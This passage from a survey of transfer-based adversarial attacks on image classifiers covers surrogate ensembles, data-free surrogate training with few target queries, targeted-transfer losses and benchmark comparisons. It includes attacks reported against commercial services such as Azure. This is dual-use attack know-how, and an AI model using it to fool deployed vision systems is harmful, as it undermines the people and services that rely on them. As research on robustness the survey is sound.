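where T is the number of surrogates and a and C are constants that depend on the setup. Every doubling therefore adds about the same number of points. If going from one surrogate to two adds five points, going from 32 to 64 also adds five, but it takes 32 more models instead of one. The pattern has to flatten out eventually, since success cannot exceed 100%. It was also less regular for small ensembles, where the result depended heavily on which models the random draw picked.

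The same pattern appeared in untargeted attacks, although the team had to lower the budget to 2/255 because success quickly approached 100% at larger budgets. Larger ensembles also raised targeted success by more than 70 percentage points against HGD, more than 30 against DiffPure and more than 20 against two models that used early versions of adversarial training.

The paper's theory gives only loose support for the formula. It treats surrogates as independent random draws from all possible classifiers and predicts that the gap between the ensemble's solution and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 64 surrogates, D/(2T) is about 1,176, but the losses in the experiment ranged from roughly 0 to 10, so the prediction applies only to far larger ensembles. Liu and colleagues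 (2024) also acknowledge that their models are not independent draws, since all of them learned from ImageNet.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their variety, because a larger random selection usually contains more architectures. Comparing 16 models from one family with 16 from many would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

Liu and colleagues (2024) found that MI-FGSM with plain averaging improved as they added surrogates, up to 30, but less than SVRE and CWA did. The average gradient shrank toward zero because the separate gradients increasingly cancelled out. A sign step doesn't depend directly on the gradient's length, but when large gradients nearly cancel, small disagreements can decide the signs. The growing cancellation could explain why CWA is useful in large ensembles but does poorly with the benchmark's four CNNs.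 The number of steps may matter too, since the benchmark allows ten and the scaling experiment used 40.

An attacker can use a larger ensemble without making each step slower. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes the selective ensemble attack, which uses a fixed number of models per step but varies which ones. For example, an attacker with 20 surrogates could use four at each of ten steps. This takes 40 gradient evaluations, the same as attacking one fixed group of four, and uses each surrogate twice on average.

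An attacker with several surrogates can also use them to choose settings without querying the target. *ViT EnsembleAttack* (Cao, 2025) adds randomness to each surrogate and uses the others as stand-in targets to find the amount that gives the best transfer. An attacker could choose FIA's layer or SGM's decay factor in the same way, but the choice would suit the real target only if that target resembled the stand-ins.

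### Dissimilar surrogates and queries to the target

Some ensemble attacks depart from the strict one-shot setting and use the target's outputs to adjust the weight given to each surrogate. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested this approach with 4, 10 and 20 surrogates and found that targeted success rose with the number used. Against DenseNet-121, ten surrogates were enough to reach 98% targeted success.

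Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *TransferBench* that earlier tests overstated how well ensemble attacks work. They compared these attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some with surrogates from the same family as the target, some with surrogates from different families, and some with a robust target. The attacks had high success rates when the surrogates were similar to the target, but did much worse when the surrogates came from other families. The team concluded that this similarity accounts for most of the reported gains and that attack design matters less. With dissimilar surrogates, the published methods did worse than simple baselines.

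Adversarial images do not always transfer better between models of the same family. In the 2016 experiments of Liu and colleagues, images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ResNet-152 and 79% for ResNet-101. The experiments used only 100 images, with larger average changes than a budget of 16/255 allows, which may have hidden real differences between the surrogates.

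Brau and colleagues also found that adjusting the weights in response to queries never did better than a plain average of the surrogates. Using the queries only to check whether an image had worked gave better results. Repeated attempts alone can raise the success rate a great deal. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, to show that queries help by improving the weights, a study has to compare its attack with one that retries without adjusting them.

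## Building a surrogate without the target's training data

Ensemble attacks use classifiers that other people have already trained, often on the same photographs as the target. An attacker facing a more unusual model, such as one that sorts a factory's own parts, may find nothing suitable to download and have to train a surrogate. Researchers often call the methods for doing this "data-free", but some use no real images and have the target label thousands or millions of synthetic ones, while others need a few real images and no queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, therefore classifies attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed its answers are, and how much relevant data the attacker has.

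| Approach | Real images for training | Queries to the target | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian augmentation | About 100 | Hundreds to thousands | Nothing |
| Generator trained from scratch | None | Thousands to millions | Number of categories |
| Images from a diffusion model | None | Optional | Category names |
| No-box auto-encoder | 20 or fewer | None | Labels for the images |
| Public pretrained model | None | None | A model for a similar task |

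An attacker who trains a surrogate queries the target only during training and can then alter any number of images without further queries. Score-based and decision-based attacks need new queries for every image. If training takes Q queries and such an attack takes q queries per image, the surrogate saves queries only when the attacker has more than Q/q images to alter.

### Jacobian augmentation

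Papernot and colleagues start with a small set of images and repeatedly double it:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, for example ten of each digit, and choose an architecture for the surrogate.
2. Ask the target to label every image that doesn't yet have a label.
3. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
4. Make one altered copy of each image, add the copies to the set, and return to step 2.

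The fourth step gives the method its name, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\,\}.$$

Here Õ(x) is the label the target gave to x, and the Jacobian J_F(x) gives the rate at which each surrogate output changes with each pixel. The formula uses the row for the target's label. Like FGSM in reverse, the step moves each pixel by λ in the direction that makes the surrogate more confident of that label. Papernot and colleagues first tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from it.

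With 100 seed images, the set doubles each round and reaches 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 images after six rounds. Each image takes one query to label, so six rounds take 6,400 queries and ten would take 102,400. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues doubled the set for only the first three rounds and then added copies of 400 randomly chosen images per round, which reduces the total for ten rounds to 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600. They also reversed the direction of the step every few rounds. In a test on digits, a surrogate trained with both changes agreed with the target on 82.9% of images, compared with 78.0% for the original method.

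In 2016 the researchers attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on MNIST using the MetaMind, Amazon and Google platforms. Against MetaMind, the attack succeeded 84.24% of the time when it started from 150 seed images, which would become 9,600 queries after six doublings. The rate was 78.72% when it started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The Amazon and Google attacks used only 800 queries each. However, the perturbation budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77/255, nearly five times the budget in the common benchmark. The Amazon and Google models also classified only about 92% of unaltered digits correctly, so they were weak targets even by the standards of the time.

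### DaST

*DaST* (data-free substitute training; Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses no seed images. It trains a second network, the generator, to turn random noise into images for the target to label. A simple generator may produce images from only a few categories, so DaST gives it a separate branch for each category, followed by layers that all the branches share.

In each round, DaST picks a category n and some noise z at random, and the nth branch produces an image G(z, n). The target labels the image or returns its probabilities. DaST then adjusts the surrogate D to reduce d, a measure of the difference between its answer and the target's. Finally, it adjusts the generator to minimize

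$$e^{-d} + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(D(G(z,n)),\,n\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and α is 0.2. The first term falls from 1 when the models agree exactly to 0.14 when d = 2. Minimizing it pushes the generator toward images on which the surrogate is still wrong, while the surrogate's own training pushes d back down. The second term encourages each branch to produce images that the surrogate puts in that branch's category. Using the target's answer here would be more reliable, but the attacker can't calculate gradients through the target. Early in training, the generator therefore depends on a surrogate that has learned very little.

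When the target returned probabilities, DaST did about as well as a surrogate trained on the target's own data. Untargeted I-FGSM succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images with DaST and 85.7% with the other surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 59.7% and 59.2%. When the target returned only labels, DaST's success fell to 64.6% on MNIST and 28.4% on CIFAR-10.

The surrogate's architecture mattered even more. Against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, DaST with probabilities succeeded on 31.7% of images using a ResNet-18 surrogate, 59.7% using ResNet-50 and 93.1% using VGG-13, a close relative of the target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could easily choose a surrogate whose attacks transfer poorly.

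Zhou and colleagues also fooled a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure on 98.35% of images using only the labels it returned, but training the surrogate took 20 million queries. In the same experiment, a decision-based attack succeeded on every image with perturbations of about the same size, using 671 queries per image. DaST therefore uses fewer queries only if the attacker has more than about 30,000 images to alter, which is three times the size of the MNIST test set. Zhou and colleagues argue that DaST's queries are harder to trace because each one uses a different image, while a decision-based attack sends many versions of the same one.

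### Collapsed and unbalanced synthetic data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, found that training the generator and surrogate against each other was unstable, and that the generator could collapse, producing nearly identical images however much the noise varied. They saw the same problems in DFME, a model-copying method that estimates the target's gradient by querying it.

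Zhang and colleagues' solution is to stop the two networks from competing. They first train a generator to make images that the surrogate assigns to randomly chosen categories, which requires no queries to the target. An additional term in the generator's training objective measures how evenly the surrogate's predictions are spread over the categories. It is zero if all images in a batch fall in the same category and highest if every category gets an equal share. Slight random changes to the chosen labels encourage variety within each category. The researchers then send the images to the target, train the surrogate on the target's answers, and begin the next round with a new generator.

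The surrogate's training gives some images extra weight. For each image, it minimizes

$$d\,(1 + \beta_1 b + \beta_2 a),$$

where b is 1 if the surrogate and target give the image different labels, and a is 1 if they give the same label to an adversarial copy made on the surrogate. Both are otherwise 0. With the default β₁ = β₂ = 1, an image can count up to three times as much as usual. The first kind of image shows where the decision boundaries differ, and the second shows where they are already close. Checking the adversarial copy takes another query.

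Zhang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on Azure with 0.46% of DaST's queries. They put DaST's total at 2 million, so their own attack would have taken about 9,200. A surrogate built with that many queries takes fewer queries in total than the decision-based attack once an attacker targets about fourteen images.

Other methods change different parts of DaST. *Delving into Data Effectively Substitute Training for Black box Attack* (2021) generates more varied images and adds adversarial examples to the surrogate's training data so that it learns more about the decision boundary. *DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) lets the surrogate's structure adapt to the target during training, which could help when the attacker has chosen an unsuitable architecture. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) introduces MetaDFME to address shifts in the generator's images during training.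 It trains the generator to keep features that remain useful throughout training while adapting quickly to the current surrogate. MetaDFME is designed to copy the target's behaviour, which may not produce the best surrogate for an attack.

### Diffusion models as the image source

A generator trained from scratch has to query the target to learn what useful images look like, but a public diffusion model can already draw most everyday objects. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) steered one such model, Stable Diffusion, with images that appeared to resemble the target's training data. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, object that this steering itself takes many queries.

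Their own method prompts Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each category's name. They generated 200,000 images per dataset, resized them, and trained a surrogate using the category in each prompt as the label. They then sent some of the images to the target, once each, and fine-tuned the surrogate on the target's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate classified 80.6% of real test images correctly before the first query and 87.9% after 200,000 queries, compared with about 93% for the target. Most of the surrogate's accuracy therefore came from its initial training on the diffusion model's images.

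The table gives success rates, in per cent, for untargeted I-FGSM when the target returns only labels. Zhang and colleagues measured the MNIST results with a budget of 32/255, and Shi and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 results with 8/255.

| Method | MNIST, 20,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 150,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian augmentation | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| DaST | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| DFME | 68.9 | 19.5 |
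| Zhang and colleagues | 95.9 | 55.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | Not tested | 70.8 |

These comparisons favour the newest method in each column. DaST reached 28.4% on CIFAR-10 in its original tests, with unlimited queries. Zhang and colleagues reported 98.0% on CIFAR-10 for their own method with a default limit of 250,000 queries, but Shi and colleagues measured only 55.4% for it with 150,000. The lower limit may explain part of this gap, but implementation differences probably matter too. The older methods also had to learn to generate images from scratch, while Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of real ones.

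Shi and colleagues report almost the same success rate for targeted I-FGSM (70.7%) as for untargeted I-FGSM (70.8%). This result needs checking because the targeted rate is far lower than the untargeted rate for every earlier method in their CIFAR-10 comparison.

### Twenty images and no queries

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) assumed that the attacker cannot query the target and has at most 20 images from two categories. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorizes them, so Li, Guo and Chen trained auto-encoders instead. These networks compress an image into a short code and then try to rebuild an image from it.

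Rebuilding the input teaches the network about edges and textures but not about what separates the categories. The team therefore tried harder tasks: restoring an image that had been rotated or had its four quarters shuffled, and turning every image of a category into one fixed example, the prototype. The prototype task worked best. If the two categories are cats and dogs, the network has to turn any cat photograph into the same cat picture and any dog photograph into the same dog picture, so its code must distinguish cats from dogs.

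An auto-encoder produces an image instead of category scores, so the attack converts distances into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_{own}}}{e^{-d_{own}} + e^{-d_{other}}},$$

where d_own and d_other are the squared distances from the network's output to the prototypes of the correct and the other category. Distances of 1 and 3 give p = 0.88. If a perturbation reverses them, p falls to 0.12. The attack lowers p with 200 steps of I-FGSM and then runs 100 steps of ILA on the code.

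Li and colleagues (2020) tested the adversarial images on eight CNNs trained on ImageNet and reported the CNNs' accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Average accuracy fell to 81.3% when the surrogate was an ordinary classifier trained on the same 20 images, to 45.4% when it was trained on the rotation task, and to 31.3% when it was trained with prototypes. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million photographs as the surrogate, average accuracy fell to 36.3%.

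Surrogates trained on only 20 images competed remarkably well with one trained on 1.2 million, but the comparison has limits. The ResNet-50 attack used only I-FGSM, one of the weakest transfer attacks in the common benchmark. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, and smaller budgets may favour the pretrained model. In a test on a commercial face-recognition service, accuracy fell to 15.4% with the auto-encoders and 14.3% with the pretrained model at a budget of 0.1, but only to 33.7% and 21.9% at 0.08. The attacker also has to train a new auto-encoder for each small group of images, for up to 15,000 steps.

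### Do matching labels mean matching gradients?

A surrogate can agree with the target on every ordinary image and still be useless for an attack. Suppose ordinary images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, that always share the same value v. The target's score is 3x₁ − x₂ and the surrogate's is −x₁ + 3x₂, so both equal 2v on these images. To lower the surrogate's score, the attacker raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. The surrogate's score falls by 4ε, but the target's rises by 4ε. The cosine similarity between the two models' gradients is −0.6.

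Querying unusual images can reveal the difference. Jacobian augmentation would lower the first pixel by λ and raise the second by λ, giving a score of 2v + 4λ on the surrogate but 2v − 4λ on the target. If the label depends on whether the score is positive, the target's label changes once λ exceeds v/2. With a smaller step the label stays the same, but a probability would still show that the score had fallen. This could be why DaST usually does better with probabilities than with labels.

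Papernot and colleagues found that the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients agreed much more often than expected by chance, especially at the pixels that matter for recognizing each digit. Agreement increased with more training rounds. Surrogates whose adversarial images transferred less well also had fewer pixels with consistently matching signs. Training a surrogate on the target's labels can therefore bring its gradients closer to the target's, at least for small digit images and simple networks.

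Accuracy is a less dependable guide to transfer. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the two were not strongly correlated after a traffic-sign surrogate with 60.1% accuracy transferred as well as two with 71.4%. In their own digit results, however, the correlation across nine architectures was 0.88, though much of this came from three networks without convolutional layers, which did poorly on both. DaST's ResNet-50 surrogate for CIFAR-10 was only 25% accurate, yet it transferred as well as a conventionally trained one. The no-box auto-encoders classified 73% of new images correctly, compared with 64% for an ordinary ResNet trained on the same images, a much smaller gap than the one in transfer.

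The clearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested their surrogate at intervals while training it on diffusion images. Attack success rose quickly over the first five passes through the data and then gradually declined, although the surrogate's accuracy kept improving. This decline fits the earlier finding that simpler, smoother surrogates often transfer better. Shi and colleagues recommend stopping early if the goal is an attack, but an attacker who cannot test images on the target doesn't know when to stop.

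### From small images to ImageNet

Most of these methods have succeeded mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 by 32 pixels. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, six rounds of Jacobian augmentation starting with ten images per category would take 640,000 queries, and DaST's generator would need 1,000 branches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes surrogate training as feasible for small targets but extremely demanding in data and computation for large ones.

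Diffusion models reduce this difficulty but do not remove it. Shi and colleagues trained a surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, and it reached 46.0% accuracy after 200,000 queries, compared with 64.6% for the target. They also tested subsets of ImageNet with larger images, but their main attack results cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The falling success rate on CIFAR-10 shows why attack success on the larger datasets cannot be inferred from surrogate accuracy.

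Collecting real images may be more practical. *SemiAdv* (2024) uses unlabelled images and queries the target for labels on some of them, only once per image. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) trains surrogates on about 1,000 web images per category, none of them from the target's training data, and tests the attacks on pretrained ImageNet models. It found that applying one fixed perturbation to every image did not work well in this setting.

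For everyday photographs, downloading a public classifier is usually easier than any of these methods. It requires no queries or training, and the strongest attacks transfer well from a single ResNet-50. Papers on data-free surrogates mostly use basic attacks such as FGSM and I-FGSM, so their results do not show how these surrogates would compare with a public classifier when both are used with stronger attacks.

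Training a surrogate makes more sense when no public model covers the target's categories, especially for a targeted attack. Even then, the attacker can fine-tune an existing model on labels from the target, as in the hybrid attacks that Suya and colleagues describe. A fair test of a data-free method would compare it with a public model fine-tuned with the same number of queries.

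## Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones. In the common benchmark, an untargeted attack on an equally weighted ensemble of CNNs fooled the four transformers on 54.4% of images, with any wrong label counted as a success. The targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of ten, but the transformers assigned the chosen label to only 0.6% of images.

### Entering a region instead of leaving one

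Suppose a target model gives a photograph a logit of 10 for the correct label, "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 1 for "teapot". An untargeted attack succeeds if it lowers the dog logit by 3. A targeted attack aimed at "teapot" must also raise the teapot logit by more than 7 to beat "wolf" and every other label.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) varied the target from the second most likely label for the clean image to the least likely of the 1,000 labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, success fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. Some images are also poor starting points whatever the target label. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often perturbations of each image would transfer, and no image had an expected targeted success rate above 60%.

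The attacker also has to find a change to the image that makes both models predict the chosen label. Different models tend to recognize the true category from similar parts of an image, so damaging those parts makes it harder for all of them to recognize. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that the parts models use are much less similar for a category that the attacker has added. One example used VGG-16 to alter a picture so that it would be classified as a marmoset, a small monkey. VGG-16 detected the marmoset in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 focused on the lower right of the picture for that category. The attack failed on ResNet-50 and two other target models.

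Zhao and colleagues argue that targeted transfer needs features of the chosen category that many models learn and people can recognize. When they removed the perturbation budget, the noise began to resemble that category. They also made a single perturbation for each label, starting from a plain grey image, with a budget of 16/255. Added to 1,000 photographs, these perturbations produced the chosen label 65.9% of the time when made and tested on VGG-16, and 22.8% in the same test on ResNet-50. A perturbation can therefore carry evidence for a label that doesn't depend on the photograph.

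However, the features need not be recognizable to people. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled images, and the networks learned useful features from the small targeted perturbations in them, so fragile features can also indicate a particular category. The success of slightly robust surrogates in targeted attacks suggests that the most useful features lie between fragile ones and those people can recognize.

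### Why cross-entropy stalls

A targeted attack usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label t. If z_j is the surrogate's logit for label j and p_t is the probability of the chosen label, then

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_t - 1.$$

The gradient is −0.5 when p_t = 0.5, −0.01 when p_t = 0.99 and −0.001 when p_t = 0.999. It shrinks by a factor of 500 as the surrogate becomes confident, even though the target model may still give the chosen label a low probability.

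Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss:

$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1.$$

The logit loss's gradient with respect to the target logit never shrinks, so the attack can keep raising that logit. Tests of both losses used a budget of 16/255 and combined momentum, TIM's smoothing and DIM's random resizing. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded when transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. It includes Po+Trip, an earlier attempt to solve the shrinking-gradient problem.

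| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |

The logit loss leads cross-entropy by less than three points after 20 steps, a common limit in earlier studies, but by 30 points after 300 steps. Untargeted attacks converge much sooner. The extra steps also let the attack use many random resizings, which seem to matter a great deal, since resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer while momentum or smoothing alone gave little. Even the logit loss reached only 9.4% success from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3.

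The vanishing gradient cannot be the whole explanation, because a sign step ignores the gradient's length and MI-FGSM's running sum uses normalized gradients. *S⁴ST* (2024) gives the gradient with respect to the features just before the surrogate's last layer, which can be rearranged as

$$-(1-p_t)\Big(w_t - \sum_{i \ne t} q_i w_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t},$$

where w_i is the last layer's weight vector for label i. The factor 1 − p_t changes only the length, so normalization cancels it.

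The gradient's length matters if the attack adds up gradients without normalizing them, as in the algorithm Zeng and colleagues print. It would then take 500 later gradients of −0.001 to cancel an early gradient of 0.5. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the chosen logit relative to the logits currently competing with it, while the logit loss raises it regardless of the others. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that under cross-entropy, the chosen logit and its competing logits rise quickly at first. The gap between them then stops growing, and all the logits fall together. Zhao and colleagues also tried the C&W loss, which uses the gap between the chosen logit and the highest other logit, without a softmax. It did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, which suggests that direction matters as well as length.

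### Poincaré distance and margins

Po+Trip makes the gradient grow instead of shrink. It divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a vector u, and compares this with a vector v that has a value just below 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rest. It then minimizes the Poincaré distance

$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

As u approaches v, the length of u approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, so the distance becomes more sensitive to small changes. A second term, the triplet loss, uses angles to move the logits toward the chosen label and away from the original one.

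In a test with several similar surrogates, Po+Trip had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the growing gradients make the attack overshoot. Sign steps are all the same size, though, so growing gradients could cause overshooting only through the running sum, where recent gradients might outweigh older ones.

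*Logit Margin Matters* keeps cross-entropy but stops it from saturating so soon. One version divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. If the target class's logit leads a single rival by 10, the gradient is about −0.00005 without this scaling. Setting T = 5 reduces the lead to 2 and makes the gradient about −0.024, roughly 500 times larger. Other versions rescale the logits by the gap between the top two, or use the angle between the features and the last layer's weights. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, Zeng and colleagues measured similar average success rates for the margin attack (39.9%) and the logit loss (38.6%), so an attacker can avoid the saturation problem without abandoning cross-entropy.

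### Methods built for a chosen label

The object-based diverse input method (ODI) renders the adversarial image on the surface of a 3D object before passing it to the surrogate. Each step uses a random object, viewpoint and lighting against a noisy background, then backpropagates the gradient through the rendering to the original pixels. The target class therefore has to remain recognizable to the surrogate when the image bends, shrinks or changes brightness.

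Clean feature mixup (CFM) makes the chosen label compete with other images inside the network. After certain convolutional layers and every fully connected layer, it mixes the adversarial image's features with those of a clean image x′ from the same batch. In outline, it replaces them with

$$(1-\eta)\,f_k(x^{adv}) + \eta\,f_k(x'),$$

where η is random. If x′ shows a church, the mixture contains evidence for "church", and the perturbation must still make "teapot" win. ILPD's mixture, by contrast, adds no evidence for other categories, because its clean features come from the same image.

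The Everywhere attack, by Zeng and colleagues, addresses the mismatch between the image regions that the surrogate and target models rely on. It divides the image into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and picks nine at random. For each one, it makes a separate image that keeps the block in its original position and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then attacks these nine images and the whole image together, aiming for the same label in all ten. In the marmoset example, the attack tries to put a marmoset in every part of the picture, so that at least one is in a region the target model relies on.

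To check this, the team used attention maps, which highlight the areas that most affect a label's score. With A_s and A_v as the highlighted areas for the surrogate and the target, they measured

$$C = \frac{|A_v \cap A_s|}{|A_v|}.$$

With a VGG-16 surrogate, C rose from 0.378 to 0.645 on ResNet-50 and from 0.251 to 0.504 on Inception-v3. This shows wider coverage, but not necessarily better agreement, because a surrogate area covering the whole image would give a C of 1 for any target.

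With a ResNet-50 surrogate, adding Everywhere raised average transfer success on four targets from 21.1% to 36.8% for cross-entropy, from 38.6% to 49.7% for the logit loss, and from 60.9% to 69.8% for CFM. But Everywhere processes ten images per step instead of one, so 200 steps require 2,000 image gradients. The comparison does not show how much the simpler attacks would gain from the same computation.

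### Benchmark results

The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, for attacks that use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SU (self-universality) attacks the whole image and a random crop together and encourages their features to match. The last four attacks were designed for untargeted use.

| Attack | Three CNNs | Four transformers | HGD | Other four defences | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
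|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Logit | 19.6 | 10.8 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Logit margin | 20.0 | 10.2 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| SU | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| ODI | 24.7 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 0.1 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| CFM | 54.7 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 0.4 | 37.7 | 32.4 |
| Everywhere | 60.5 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 0.6 | 41.3 | 36.4 |
| BSR | 22.7 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 17.2 |
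| DeCoWA | 19.2 | 30.9 | 27.5 | 0.1 | 23.8 | 17.4 |
| L2T | 82.8 | 73.7 | 86.8 | 1.5 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| OPS | 24.3 | 23.2 | 70.0 | 42.4 | 37.7 | 33.8 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T, an untargeted design, beats Everywhere, a targeted one, by at least 15 points on every undefended target. Two other untargeted designs, BSR and DeCoWA, also do better on average than the targeted designs ODI and SU. These results do not support the paper's conclusions that Everywhere is the best input-transformation attack and that targeted designs generally beat untargeted ones. An attacker can adapt the untargeted methods by changing the loss, and the varied images they produce help a targeted attack for the same reason that random resizing does.

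Methods that change the untargeted objective do not adapt as easily. BFA, the best feature-level attack in the untargeted tests, averages only 4.3%, and ILPD averages 1.6%. BFA's weights identify the features that support the correct label, but destroying those features does not create evidence for another label.

The logit attack's low score may understate its strength. It produced the chosen label on only 57.2% of images even on its own surrogate, where Po+Trip succeeded every time. Zhao and colleagues reported a 62.7% success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, compared with 22.8% in the benchmark. Different pretrained weights may partly explain the gap, since newer versions of ResNet-50 are more robust. The ranking of SU and ODI also depends on the experiment. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports an average gain of 6% for SU over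 ODI, while ODI's average in the benchmark is twice SU's.

Using several surrogates helps only if the attack can fit them all. The equal-weight ensemble has a published average success rate of 26.2%, but nearly all of its successes are on the four CNNs, and it averages 0.3% on the other nine models. AdaEA reaches the chosen label on 78.2% of images for Inception-v3 but only 0.5% for VGG-16, perhaps because its adaptive weights favour one surrogate. SVRE averages 9.6%, while MBA averages 40.5% and SASD-WS, which retrains the surrogate to flatten its loss, averages 42.2%. Zhao and colleagues raised success on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 99.4% by attacking four ResNets at once, using the logit loss and random resizing.

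### The OPS results on defended models

Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark succeeds more than 0.3% of the time against the adversarially trained model, AT, or 0.4% against the smoothed model, RS. These rates are more informative than the untargeted ones because a model that misclassifies a clean image will rarely give the chosen label by chance. HGD offers much less protection, and L2T succeeds against it more often than against VGG-16.

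The reported success rate of OPS is 45.2% against AT, 36.3% against RS, 48.8% against NRP and 39.1% against DiffPure, but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. The figures for the defences most likely include images given any wrong label, not just the target label. In the untargeted tests, even I-FGSM scored 39.7% on AT and 26.2% on RS, so rates of 45% and 36% would be unremarkable there.

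The original OPS paper does not settle the question, because Guo and colleagues designed the attack to raise the loss for the correct label, and their main experiments are all untargeted, with ten steps. If the true targeted rates on those four defences are close to zero, OPS's published average would fall from 37.7% to about 25%, even if its 70.0% on HGD is correct. The results on defended models should not count as evidence of targeted transfer until somebody reruns the attack and checks which labels the models return.

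### Generators, fine-tuning and added content

Another approach trains a generator to produce perturbations for a chosen label. TTP needs a separate generator for every pair of surrogate and label, so covering all ImageNet labels would take 1,000 generators for one surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found that TTP slightly outperformed the logit attack with a single surrogate at a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, the logit attack did better on DenseNet-121 (44.5% compared with 37.5%), perhaps because TTP relies on large visible patterns. In the common benchmark, TTP averages 29.9%. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers while limiting the disagreement between them. It averages 46.8%, higher than any attack in the table except L2T.

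An attacker can also improve a finished adversarial image instead of running hundreds more steps from the start. Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) strengthens features of the target class in a middle layer and suppresses those of the original class. It averages 13.3% in the benchmark, so it doesn't make up for a weak starting attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) extends the idea by averaging along the path the image takes during fine-tuning.

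*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) generates an image that keeps its original subject but also contains other content, called the carrier, which can be related to the chosen label. Its theory uses the margin

$$\gamma = p_t - \max_{y \ne t} p_y,$$

which is positive when the chosen label wins. If an ideal classifier has a margin of 0.5 and real models' margins differ from it by 0.1 on average, then at most 20% of those models can fail to return the chosen label. A larger margin gives a stronger guarantee. But the proof assumes that carriers more closely related to the label never reduce the ideal margin, so experiments have to establish whether they help in practice. Adding content to a scene also changes the problem: a model that reports an object visible in the picture has not necessarily made the kind of mistake that a small perturbation causes.

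## Comparing attacks fairly

An attack's success rate depends on its settings, the surrogate and the targets, and changing any of these may change which attack performs best. The common benchmark fixes the perturbation budget, the number of steps and usually the surrogate, but it runs each attack at its own default settings. For example, PGN uses 40 times as many gradient evaluations per image as DIM. Success rates alone therefore cannot show whether a new attack uses a better idea or just averages more gradients.

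### Equal numbers of copies

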